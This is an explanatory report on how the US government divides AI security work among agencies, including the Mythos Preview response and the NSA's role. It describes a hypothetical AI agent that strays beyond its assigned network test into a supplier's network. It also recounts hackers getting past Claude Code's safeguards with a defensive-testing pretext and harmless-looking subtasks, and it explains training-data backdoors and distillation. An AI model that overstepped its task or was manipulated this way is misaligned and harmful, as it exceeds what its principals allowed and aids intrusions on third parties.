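# Who Secures AI in Government: Coordination Across Agencies and the Role of Intelligence Services

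## What is AI security, and which kinds of public body deal with it?

AI security is the work of protecting artificial intelligence systems from theft, tampering and disruption. Many officials also use the term more widely, to include protecting people from harm caused by AI systems or by others using them. The work is usually divided among intelligence services, defence ministries, civilian cyber agencies, standards institutes, police forces and sector departments, while private companies own most of the systems. How governments should divide the work, and how much of it should go to intelligence services, became a pressing question in the United States in June 2026. That month, President Donald Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a formal part in judging the most capable AI models. The NSA collects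 signals intelligence, which means intelligence from communications and computer systems.

The same month, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It defines AI security narrowly, as applying suitable protections across the whole "AI technology stack" so that AI systems keep their confidentiality, integrity and availability from design through deployment. The stack includes chips and servers, cloud services, data pipelines, models and the applications built on them.

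Confidentiality, integrity and availability come from ordinary computer security, and Congress defined all three in the federal information security law, in the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* title. Confidentiality means respecting authorised limits on who may see and disclose information. The obvious AI example is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without being monitored.

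Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. Suppose a bank trains a model to spot fraud, and an insider adds a few thousand doctored records to the training data that teach the model to pass any payment with a certain reference. The insider has taken nothing, and the model works normally on every other payment.

Availability means timely and reliable access. An attacker could deny it by flooding a hospital's diagnostic system with traffic until doctors cannot use it. Trump also treated suppliers as a possible threat to availability. He told the national security agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that neither an adversary nor a commercial entity can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend.

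Some threats to AI do not quite fit these categories. In a distillation attack, someone trains a rival model on large numbers of another model's answers without permission. The attacker may never break into anything, and the harm comes from collecting many answers, since any one of them is harmless. Trump listed malicious distillation among the threats that agencies should help companies resist, so he evidently considers it a security matter.

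The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center defines AI security more loosely on its web page, as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". (The NSA now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence".) Learning the wrong thing is roughly an integrity problem, and revealing it is a confidentiality problem. Doing the wrong thing is harder to classify, because a model can be secret, unaltered and running normally and still do something its owner never wanted.

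### Three jobs under one name

The definition in NSPM-11 covers protecting AI systems from attack, such as a foreign intelligence service copying a model's weights or a criminal poisoning its training data. Much of the defence is ordinary computer security, but the NSA adds some less familiar things to protect, including the training data, the frameworks engineers use for training and the model's abilities.

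Protecting other people from misuse of AI is a different job, because here the AI system is the attacker's tool. A model with well-guarded weights and reliable servers can still help a paying customer break into a water company. The *Artificial Intelligence* page of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American civilian body that defends federal networks, treats protecting AI systems from cyber threats and deterring malicious use of AI against critical infrastructure as separate aims. CISA also wants to use AI in its own defensive work, which people sometimes call AI security too. The classified tests that Trump ordered in June concern misuse, because they measure how capable a model is at cyber operations, not how well its owner guards it.

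AI systems can also act outside their instructions, even when there is no human attacker. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that can take actions with software tools, to test the company's own network for weaknesses, and the agent finds a route into a supplier's network and carries on. Researchers usually call this a problem of AI safety or control, and NSPM-11 has separate terms for it: "controllability", the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, and "steerability", the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. The White House definition of AI incident response covers unintentional malfunctions as well as attacks, but it refers to degraded performance and to lost or spilled data, so it arguably excludes an agent that performs well against the wrong target.

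These jobs require different knowledge, but a failure in one can cause problems in another. For example, a thief who steals a model's weights can remove the safeguards that stopped it from helping criminals, leaving someone else to deal with the misuse.

### The kinds of body involved

Names and boundaries differ between countries, and some bodies combine two of the roles below.

A foreign intelligence agency finds out what other states and foreign groups are hiding. The law typically lets it intercept communications and break into computers abroad, while restricting what it may do to people at home. It works almost entirely in secret, because disclosing what it knows can reveal how it found out. A domestic security service looks for spies, saboteurs and terrorists inside the country. It can usually watch suspects under warrant and vet people for sensitive jobs, but in many countries it cannot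 arrest anyone. It also keeps its files secret, but it has to talk to possible targets, such as an AI company whose engineer has drawn the interest of a foreign recruiter.

Defence ministries run armed forces and buy what those forces need. They command their own personnel and networks, but their main influence over AI companies comes through contracts. In NSPM-11, Trump directed the heads of the defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct that conflicts with his policy. Defence ministries keep war plans and weapons details secret but do much of their buying in the open.

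A civilian cyber agency protects the government's everyday networks and helps others protect theirs. It may be able to give orders to other departments, but it mostly advises private firms. CISA's page, for example, uses the verbs "assess", "assist" and "recommend". The agency publishes as much as it can, because warnings protect more networks when more people read them. Standards and testing institutes have even less power to give orders. They work out how to measure things, including how to test an AI model, and publish their methods so that others can check and copy them. But they keep commercial secrets, because companies won't hand over unreleased models otherwise.

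Police and prosecutors investigate crimes and bring the people responsible to court. They can search, seize and arrest under legal supervision. They keep an investigation quiet while it runs, but at trial they have to show their evidence, which makes secret intelligence awkward for them to use.

Sector departments and regulators oversee sectors such as energy, health or finance. Many can license, inspect and fine the firms in their sector, mostly under public rules. They know what happens when, for example, a hospital's systems go down, but they tend to have few staff cleared to read secret reports.

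The companies that own the models are not public bodies, but public bodies can do little without them. The companies hold the weights and the usage records, and they can suspend a customer or change a model within hours. Their secrecy protects trade secrets and reputation. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own, and that the United States "cannot easily walk away from" the technology.

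### Authorities, classification and clearance

Officials use "authorities" to mean the legal powers that allow an agency to do a particular thing. These are separate from skill, so an agency may have the best analysts in the country for finding an intruder in a hospital's network and still have no legal right to look there.

Under the U.S. Code, for instance, the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, may hunt for threats inside federal systems with or without notifying the agency concerned. The Secretary may also issue "binding operational directives", which are compulsory instructions to agencies. Those provisions don't give the Secretary either power over ordinary private companies. A president can tell agencies how to use their existing authorities but cannot simply give them new ones, and Trump included the usual clause in NSPM-11 that nothing in it impairs authority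 granted by law. He told defence and intelligence chiefs to help secure the leading AI companies through partnerships with "willing" firms.

Classification is the system a government uses to mark information as secret and limit who may see it. In the United States, presidents have mostly set the rules by executive order, though Congress has legislated on some aspects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), issued by President Barack Obama, sets three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably cause: "Confidential" for damage to national security, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. The category that most obviously fits the results of a government test of a model's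 hacking ability is the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security. The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

The order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A company's model weights therefore do not become classified merely because their theft would be dangerous. Two files whose theft would have the same consequences can fall under completely different rules if one is in an NSA building and the other is on a company's servers.

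A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. Before the person can see it, Obama's order also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the particular information. Agencies may share classified material with one another if the recipients meet those conditions, unless the originating agency has marked it as needing prior permission. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to someone without clearance to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Otherwise, the cleanest solution is to put the secret part of a warning in a separate annex, which the order tells officials to do whenever practicable.

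The government can also withdraw a clearance, so a company that relies on cleared staff to receive government warnings could lose access to them. CPO Magazine, a trade publication, reported that in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former CISA director whom he had fired in 2020, and asked the Justice Department to investigate him. Krebs then resigned from the security firm SentinelOne.

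### National security systems and everything else

American law also distinguishes "national security systems" from other government information systems, which determines whose rules apply to a given computer. A national security system is an information system that an agency, or a contractor or other organisation on its behalf, uses or operates for certain purposes. These are intelligence activities, codes and code-breaking related to national security, command of military forces, equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, and anything else critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission. A system also qualifies if classification procedures protect it at all times. Routine business systems such as payroll, finance and logistics do not count merely because a military mission relies on them.

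Whether a system counts as a national security system depends on what it is for, whatever technology it uses. The same commercial AI model could help one office of the defence department plan operations and another answer questions about pay, under different rules. The Secretary of Homeland Security's authority does not extend to national security systems or to certain other defence and intelligence systems. CPO Magazine reports that when Trump ordered a move in 2025 to encryption that future quantum computers should not be able to break, the White House budget office was to oversee the change in civilian agencies and the NSA was to handle national security systems. In NSPM-11, Trump asked for a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems, but wanted it to match the civilian rules as far as appropriate.

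An AI company's own training cluster, if it does no government work, does not belong to an agency or serve one, so neither set of federal security rules applies to it, even if a foreign government wants what is on it.

### Whole of government, or one lead agency

Because many public bodies each handle part of AI security, governments commonly organise the work in one of two ways. In a whole-of-government approach, several departments follow one shared plan for a problem that none of them is solely responsible for. Alternatively, governments can name a lead agency, which is accountable for the task while other bodies support it.

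The phrase "whole of government" comes from public administration and predates concern about AI. Christensen and Lægreid (2007), in *The Whole-of-Government Approach to Public Sector Reform*, begin their account with Tony Blair's British government, which introduced "joined-up government" in 1997 to deal with "wicked" problems that crossed departmental boundaries. They saw it largely as a reaction to two decades of reforms that had split public services into single-purpose organisations, each with its own targets. Terrorism and other threats gave governments a further reason to share information. An Australian government committee supplied the standard definition in 2004: agencies "working across portfolio boundaries to achieve a shared goal". The idea is older, at least in Australia, where Hunt (2005), in *Whole-of-government*, found it in a 1976 royal commission report. Canadians called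 much the same thing horizontal management.

The lead-agency and coordination models overlap in practice. Christensen and Lægreid listed lead agencies, task forces and policy "tsars" among the devices that Australia and New Zealand used to make departments cooperate. A lead agency is an alternative to coordination only when it takes over decisions as well as chairing meetings.

Sharing work between agencies has drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. It takes a lot of time and can make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. The "silos" that reformers complain about often exist for good reasons, since specialists need boundaries to do their work. Putting one agency in charge makes responsibility clearer, but that agency will probably approach the whole task in its own way. An intelligence agency, for example, is used to working in secret.

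Christensen and Lægreid found no body of studies that could show whether whole-of-government reforms had increased collaboration. Hunt, who interviewed officials working on child and youth health policy in Australia's health department, also thought the case for such reforms was unproven, and she attributed much of their success or failure to trust and personal relationships. The closest precedent in security is the American reorganisation after the attacks of September 2001. Christensen and Lægreid wrote that nearly everyone agreed that fighting terrorism required coordination, but critics still called the new structure far too complex and ineffective.

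## Why is AI security said to need the whole of government?

Trump gave the official reason in one clause of the White House's June executive order, number 14409. Advanced AI, he wrote in Section 1, brings "new national security considerations that require coordinated action across executive departments and agencies". He didn't say why. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), had made the case at length seven months earlier for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Put as premises, the argument is roughly this:

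- AI threats cross the legal boundaries between agencies.
- The knowledge needed to deal with them is scattered among secret agencies, open agencies and private companies.
- No agency has all the powers that a response would require.
- Agencies that act separately burden companies with overlapping requests and still leave gaps.

So agencies have to plan and act together.

The claim that AI attacks cross agency boundaries is plausible. An attack on a bank concerns the Treasury, one on a civilian federal network concerns CISA, and one on an air base concerns the defence department. A criminal with a capable model could try all three in an afternoon. Egan and colleagues expect a serious AI incident to affect infrastructure, finance and defence at the same time, in ways that no agency's jurisdiction covers.

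On knowledge, they call AI risk "a public problem in private hands". AI companies understand their models best, but the government knows far more about weapons. Since early 2024, for example, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the energy department that looks after American warheads, to find out whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Secrecy divides knowledge further, because officials who follow "need to know" rules tend to share too little. According to Egan and colleagues, the commission on the September 2001 attacks concluded that the government already had the intelligence to anticipate them, but that it was spread across separate agencies.

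The limits on each agency's powers are mostly legal. In 2024 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect a remote-access product within two days, after its maker disclosed a critical flaw. The NSA can order similar steps on national security systems, but neither power covers an AI company that does no government work.

The premise about burdens and gaps has the least evidence behind it. Trump evidently believed it, since he told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that "coordinates and deconflicts" the search for software flaws. Without one, several agencies and AI companies might all scan the same popular program and send its maintainers the same bug report, while nobody looks at the obscure software that runs a water plant. Egan and colleagues draw an analogy to aviation. Before 1958, several American agencies and the military shared oversight of flying, which led to bureaucratic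 conflict and weak enforcement. But Congress solved that problem by creating one regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, so the example supports consolidation at least as much as coordination.

### If a foreign state copied a model's weights

Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits a contractor at an American AI company. Over a long weekend he copies the weights of the company's best unreleased model to a server abroad, and on Tuesday an engineer notices the traffic.

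The company knows that a contractor took its model, but not who has it now. It calls the FBI, which leads federal investigations of computer intrusions. The NSA might learn from intercepted messages which intelligence service the contractor worked for, but its report would be secret, and perhaps nobody on the company's security team has a clearance to read it. Someone also has to work out what the thief can do with the model. If government testers examined it earlier, they may know that it is good at finding flaws in the software that controls power stations. Otherwise, they have to rely on what the company tells them.

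*Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (2026) is a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. Based on the roles it describes, the work would probably be divided as follows.

| Task | Who would probably do it | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the theft | The company, or the firm that rents it computing power | The company may see the loss without knowing the thief |
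| Identify the thief | The NSA and other intelligence agencies abroad, the FBI at home | The best evidence may be too secret to show the company |
| Judge what the model can do | CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre; the NSA for hacking ability; energy department laboratories for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers | They may never have had access to the model |
| Warn likely victims | CISA, and sector departments such as the Treasury for banks | Private firms can ignore the advice |
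| Prosecute | The Justice Department, with evidence from the FBI | The organisers are abroad, and a trial exposes sources |
| Restrict trade | The Commerce Department for exports, the Treasury for sanctions | The main sanctions law requires the president to declare an emergency |

Some of these obstacles are smaller than they look. Presidents have relied on that sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, in 65 of the 71 emergencies they have declared since 1976. Trade controls would also still be useful after the theft, because the thief needs many advanced chips to run the model at scale. Other obstacles are easy to miss. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A contractor who steals an AI model by ordinary means has committed a crime, but that instruction doesn't obviously cover him.

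The agencies' tasks interfere with one another, which is harder to fix than the many problems a good contact list would solve. CISA would want to warn power companies immediately, but the FBI would want silence until it had arrested the contractor, and the NSA might object to any warning specific enough to reveal its source. Each agency would be doing its job properly, so somebody has to decide which job comes first, and the premises don't establish who that should be.

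### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

The US government faced a real test on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important systems before similar models became available.

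A week before Anthropic released Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and two security firms on a call about model security and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026) describes an April call that was probably the same one. In that account, Vance worried about small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments weren't equipped to defend.

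On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the chief executives of the largest banks to the Treasury, including those of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting who thought Powell's presence showed that the worry was about the whole financial system, not the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic. Within days, the Bank of Canada had met with Canadian lenders.

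Nobody had put the Treasury in charge of AI, and Horizon notes that few would have predicted its role six months earlier. But it is responsible for the security of the banking sector, so it had a reason to act and contacts to draw on. Bessent's personality probably mattered too. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) quotes a source saying that companies and infrastructure operators trusted him as "a sober actor". He also seems to have been more alarmed than most of his colleagues.

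Much of the response was improvised. The bankers happened to be in Washington for an industry meeting, and Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury", according to the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett, quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Hassett also told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". No US licensing rule required Anthropic to wait.

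Parts of the government also disagreed over how to deal with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos. When Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the meeting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Soon afterwards the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies work around the Pentagon's label. At the same time, it opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* (2026).

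The White House chose Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lead the response. He was the obvious choice because Congress had created his office in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy, but Bessent thought he was moving too slowly. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, reported that the two men disagreed about their "lanes". Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved. A White House spokeswoman said they were working closely together.

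Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks warned that the order could slow American companies. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross had advance notice. Trump signed an order on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement.

The squabbling and the contradictory treatment of Anthropic are fair arguments for coordination. But one minister took the fastest and most useful step, the meeting with the banks, without waiting for a process. The drawback was that help went first to the sector with a powerful ally. Vance had also worried about hospitals and water plants, but not until the June order did Trump tell CISA to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get better defensive tools.

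### What coordination costs

Pollitt's *Joined-up Government* (2003), an early survey of the field, examined the costs and risks of the approach as well as its aims. Christensen and Lægreid cite his point that shared targets do little unless they have the same status as each organisation's own targets, and they thought shared targets in American government lacked that status.

In 2008, for example, British ministers introduced 30 agreements that required departments to pursue goals together, each with its own board. Parker (2009), in *Joining the round table*, found that often only the boards were new. Money still went to departments, and ministers did not treat the shared goals as a priority. He wrote that such work absorbs "a huge amount of bureaucratic energy" and that officials' accountability to their superiors nearly always outweighs their accountability to colleagues elsewhere. He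 advised having few joint goals. The Dutch government had ten, with pooled budgets.

An official on loan from the Treasury to a joint AI group still depends on the Treasury for promotion. Australian researchers saw something similar in a national programme on social exclusion, where lines of accountability stayed unclear or unchanged even though officials were supposed to work in a new way. The Mandarin's *Joined-up government* reports their finding that units set up between departments had become a "must have" although they worked against integration.

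Christensen and Lægreid also suggest, more cynically, that "whole of government" is partly a buzzword. Few people oppose cooperation, so leaders can look serious by calling for it without funding anything. The June order is open to this criticism. Trump made CISA, the Treasury and the NSA jointly responsible for a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, with a deadline of 60 days. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, pointed out that his administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and that the agency had had no Senate-confirmed leader since he took office. More coordination won't help if one of the three agencies lacks the staff to take part.

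Most of this research concerns social policy, where there is no enemy and delay is rarely dangerous. Urgency might make agencies cooperate better, as it did for a few days in April. But budgets and promotions work in much the same way in security departments as in social policy ones, and the dispute over "lanes" began while Mythos was still causing alarm.

### One lead agency instead

An alternative is to put one official in charge. In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, published the day Trump signed the June order, Frazier (2026) argues for strengthening the national cyber director. The director's office has 85 staff and no control over what other departments spend on cyber defence. When the office was new, two specialists warned that the director had duties but few powers of his own, so his influence would depend on his closeness to the president. The events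 of April and May fit that warning well.

Frazier's model for the cyber director is the United States Trade Representative. The State Department led trade negotiations until 1962, when Congress, worried that diplomats were sacrificing commercial interests, moved the job to a new office in the White House. By the end of the 1970s, Congress had given it "primary responsibility" for trade policy. Frazier would give the cyber director a similarly worded mandate and authority over cyber spending.

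A clear lead would have helped in the weights example, because it could have decided whether to warn the power companies before the FBI made its arrest. But a trade negotiator's subject is fairly stable, while AI threats may not stay in one field. The agencies now most involved have that role because the latest models are good at hacking. Horizon mentions that former White House adviser Dean Ball expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, though many others doubt it. If he is right, a lead agency chosen for its cyber skills would be in charge of a problem that health officials understand better.

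Egan and colleagues propose a compromise in which CAISI would lead on AI risks while other agencies kept their own expertise. They would also add a permanent working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council. The working group would be modeled on the Cyber Response Group, which a 2016 presidential memorandum set up and which meets regularly, not only in emergencies. This seems more sensible than concentrating the work in one agency or dispersing it with no lead. But it leaves the worst disagreements to the White House, so its success would depend on how well the people there get along.

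### When agencies stop sharing

Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence after the 2001 attacks to make secretive agencies work together. One of its tasks is to combine the views of 18 intelligence agencies. *'Little lily pads'* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, describes how badly that arrangement broke down during Trump's second term.

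Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, fell out with the CIA after her office revoked the security clearances of current and former intelligence officials. In 2025 the CIA stopped co-authoring the assessments of the National Intelligence Council, the group in her office that writes the agencies' shared judgements. The council had relied on CIA analysts for subjects such as Iran and Russia. It also lost staff, and two people familiar with the matter said it produced assessments more slowly afterwards. Five officials said none of those assessments focused on the war in Iran. Gabbard's office also twice briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to Congress after accusing lawmakers of leaking.

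Late in 2025 the FBI withheld some intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks. The centre's head, Joe Kent, had tried to look into the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk, and FBI leaders told him the centre was overstepping its authority. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, said the disruption left officials with separate sets of information, so that "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to". The same dispute could easily arise over stolen model weights, where the FBI would be investigating a crime while an intelligence agency pursued the foreign intelligence service behind it.

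The agencies dispute parts of this. The CIA says it "participates fully" in the council's work, and an official in the director's office said the number of assessments was close to historical levels. Most of the critics are anonymous, and some lost their jobs under Trump. Still, the details are specific, and several sources describe the same quarrels. Congress had not abolished the coordinating office or changed its legal purpose. Wiles had to intervene several times to calm the two sides, although the office was supposed to make such intervention unnecessary.

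Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and Jay Clayton took over in August. He has resumed briefing Congress on election threats, and one official praised him for valuing the council, which Gabbard did not use. But two officials said problems from the feud persist, and the CIA has not resumed co-authoring the council's assessments.

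## What can an intelligence agency do for AI security that others cannot?

Intelligence agencies tend to claim five advantages in AI security. They may know which foreign groups are going after AI developers. Their staff know how to break into systems, and so how to stop others from doing it. Those staff hold clearances and can work on classified computers. Some of these agencies are legally responsible for their government's most sensitive systems, and they can talk in secret to their counterparts in allied countries. The NSA is the best place to test these claims, because it has had a unit working on AI security since 2023.

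### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023) reported him saying that a recent NSA study had found the agency should do more to secure AI. The armed forces and their suppliers were buying and building more of it, and he expected adversaries to start looking for weaknesses in American and allied systems. SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center* reported that the study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. Nakasone, who also had China in mind, said the United States was ahead in AI but shouldn't take its lead for granted.

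His argument was partly a forecast. In public, at least, he described attacks he expected and gave no example of a foreign service stealing or sabotaging an American model.

Nakasone put the new unit inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. Its job was to turn foreign intelligence into advice, including best practices, ways to evaluate AI systems and frameworks for judging risk. The Record reported that it would also help companies understand threats to their intellectual property. But its ultimate aim was limited to the secure use of AI in national security systems and by military suppliers.

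Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, described the work more broadly a year later. He told a cyber conference that the centre could help protect intellectual property and also defend models "to ensure that they're being used properly", according to the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. But a company that sells access to a model is usually better placed to see how its customers use it.

### Responsibility for national security systems

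Legal responsibility is the easiest of the five advantages to confirm. The NSA says its cybersecurity mission is to prevent and eradicate threats to national security systems, with a focus on the defence industry. If an army command wants to run a commercial AI model on a secret network, the NSA has to consider whether the model is safe to install.

The NSA centre addressed this problem in its first publication, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which it wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance is mainly for organisations that run externally built AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud.

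Suppose a company that makes parts for fighter jets buys a model to sort maintenance reports. The agencies advise the company to start by getting a threat model from the developer, which is a written account of who might attack the system and how. Before running the model on its office network, the company should inspect it in an isolated environment, scan it for malicious code, and use digital signatures and checksums to confirm that nobody altered the files in transit. Once the model is running, the company should log inputs, outputs and errors, and watch for very frequent or repetitive inputs, which can mean that someone is probing the model. It should repeat the full evaluation after each update and always be able to go back to the last version that worked.

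The strictest advice is about the weights. The operator should encrypt them, keep the encryption keys in a separate hardened device, and store the weights in a highly restricted part of the network. Only a few people should have access, and two of them should have to act together. The agencies also suggest turning off hardware communication features the system doesn't need, and guarding against attackers who work out a machine's secrets from its electrical or radio emissions.

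The NSA (2025) and most of the same partners followed this with guidance on the data used to train and operate AI. It covers three risks. The first is the data supply chain, since an organisation may collect data from sources it can't vouch for. The second is deliberate tampering, and the third is "data drift", where the data reaching a model gradually stops resembling its training data as the world changes. Drift can look like an attack because both can make a working model start making mistakes. Knowing where each batch of data came from and whether anyone has changed it since helps tell them apart, so the agencies recommend tracking the origin of data and using digital signatures to mark approved versions.

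Little of the 2024 guidance required an intelligence agency. Its advice matches basic security goals that CISA and the standards institute NIST had already published, and a good consultant could have written most of it. The advice on emissions is an exception, since few ordinary businesses have to think about an enemy nearby intercepting radio signals from their equipment.

The guidance also leaves out two important groups. It doesn't cover organisations that only use an AI system hosted by another company, which probably describes most of the hospitals and small banks that Vance worried about in April. It also isn't meant for developers of the leading models, and refers them to an earlier set of guidelines on designing and developing AI. So the NSA has a clear duty towards the military's copy of a model, but not towards the original on a company's servers.

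### Knowing who is attacking

An intelligence agency can sometimes observe the people planning an operation, by listening to the foreign officers who choose the targets or by reading files on their computers. It may therefore learn about an operation before it starts, and may also find out that odd events at four different companies belong to one campaign, and who ordered it. An AI company can see the traffic that reaches its own servers, but it has no way to overhear a plan. Its security team can often tell that an intruder is skilled but can't easily tell whether he works for a government.

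This advantage is smaller when attackers use a company's own product. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored, had used its programming tool Claude Code to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had got into a few of them. The hackers told the model that it was doing defensive security testing, and broke the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The company noticed the activity in mid-September, spent about ten days working out its extent, closed the accounts, and alerted the victims and the authorities.

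Anthropic found all of this in its own records, because the hackers' instructions had to pass through its servers. An agency that collects foreign intelligence can't simply search those servers. But outsiders had to take much of Anthropic's account on trust. Security researchers complained that the company had published almost none of the technical traces they needed to check its conclusions or look for the same intruders elsewhere.

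Intelligence agencies have a clearer edge over private security firms when attackers have not yet left traces on a network, as when a foreign service is still trying to recruit an employee. Private firms have long identified state hackers from the traces they leave on the networks they break into. In 2013 the American firm Mandiant traced a hacking group to a unit of the Chinese army, largely from evidence it had collected while investigating break-ins at its customers.

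### From a secret report to a warning that a company can use

Knowing about a planned theft doesn't help the victim until someone tells the victim, in terms it can act on. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign intelligence officer tells a colleague that a technician at a data centre in Texas has agreed to help, and that they will have "the big model" by the end of the month. The data centre rents computers to an American AI company. The warning would probably have to go through these steps:

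1. **Someone has to notice the message.** It's one of a huge number, possibly in a language that few analysts read, and the analyst has to understand that "the big model" means an AI system. This could take an hour or three weeks.
2. **The analyst writes a secret report.** NSA analysts normally replace the names of American people and companies with labels such as "a US company", to protect the privacy of people the agency isn't targeting. An FBI agent who reads the report may have to ask for the name before calling anyone.
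3. **The owners of the information agree to share it.** The agency that produced the report may have to give its permission, and so may an allied service if it intercepted the message.
4. **Someone writes a version without the secrets.** Officials call this a "tearline", from the days when a reader could tear off the less sensitive bottom part of a page. The officer, the date and the exact words come out, because any of them could tell the foreign service which of its channels the NSA is reading. What's left might be "foreign intelligence services may seek access to AI models through data centre staff".
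5. **The FBI or CISA contacts the company.** If one employee has a clearance, she may get the fuller version in a secure room, but she can't repeat it to the colleagues who would have to check the technician's account.
6. **The company tries to do something with it.** Its engineers need something to search for, such as a name, a network address or a time.

The most useful details often would expose the source. The original message would have let the company lock out one technician that same afternoon, but the version without secrets contains only a general warning to be careful about data centre staff, which the company presumably already knew.

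Technical details are usually easier to share than human ones. A network address that hackers use could turn up in any victim's logs, so sharing it reveals less about how the agency got it. A company that receives the address can also check it against its own records within minutes. But if fifty companies block the same address on the same morning, the hackers may guess that someone has been reading their messages.

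An agency head could use the emergency exception to skip some of this, but officials might disagree about whether a stolen AI model qualifies. The fastest route is probably a phone call from a senior official who is willing to take a risk, so speed depends on who is in charge at the time.

### The warning about Chinese distillation

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI released *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the best public example of agencies sharing what they know with AI companies. They accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models by collecting billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They marked the advisory "TLP:CLEAR", which means anyone may share it.

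The companies had raised the alarm first. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three of the six, and reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April, a memo from the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*. The agencies' advisory came more than six months after Anthropic's post. The agencies may have warned companies privately before then, but they haven't said so.

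Anthropic was also more open about its evidence. It said it linked accounts to Moonshot because details attached to the accounts' requests matched the public profiles of the firm's senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and saw the firm redirect nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model. In their passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies assert what the firms did and list the models they copied, but don't explain how they know.

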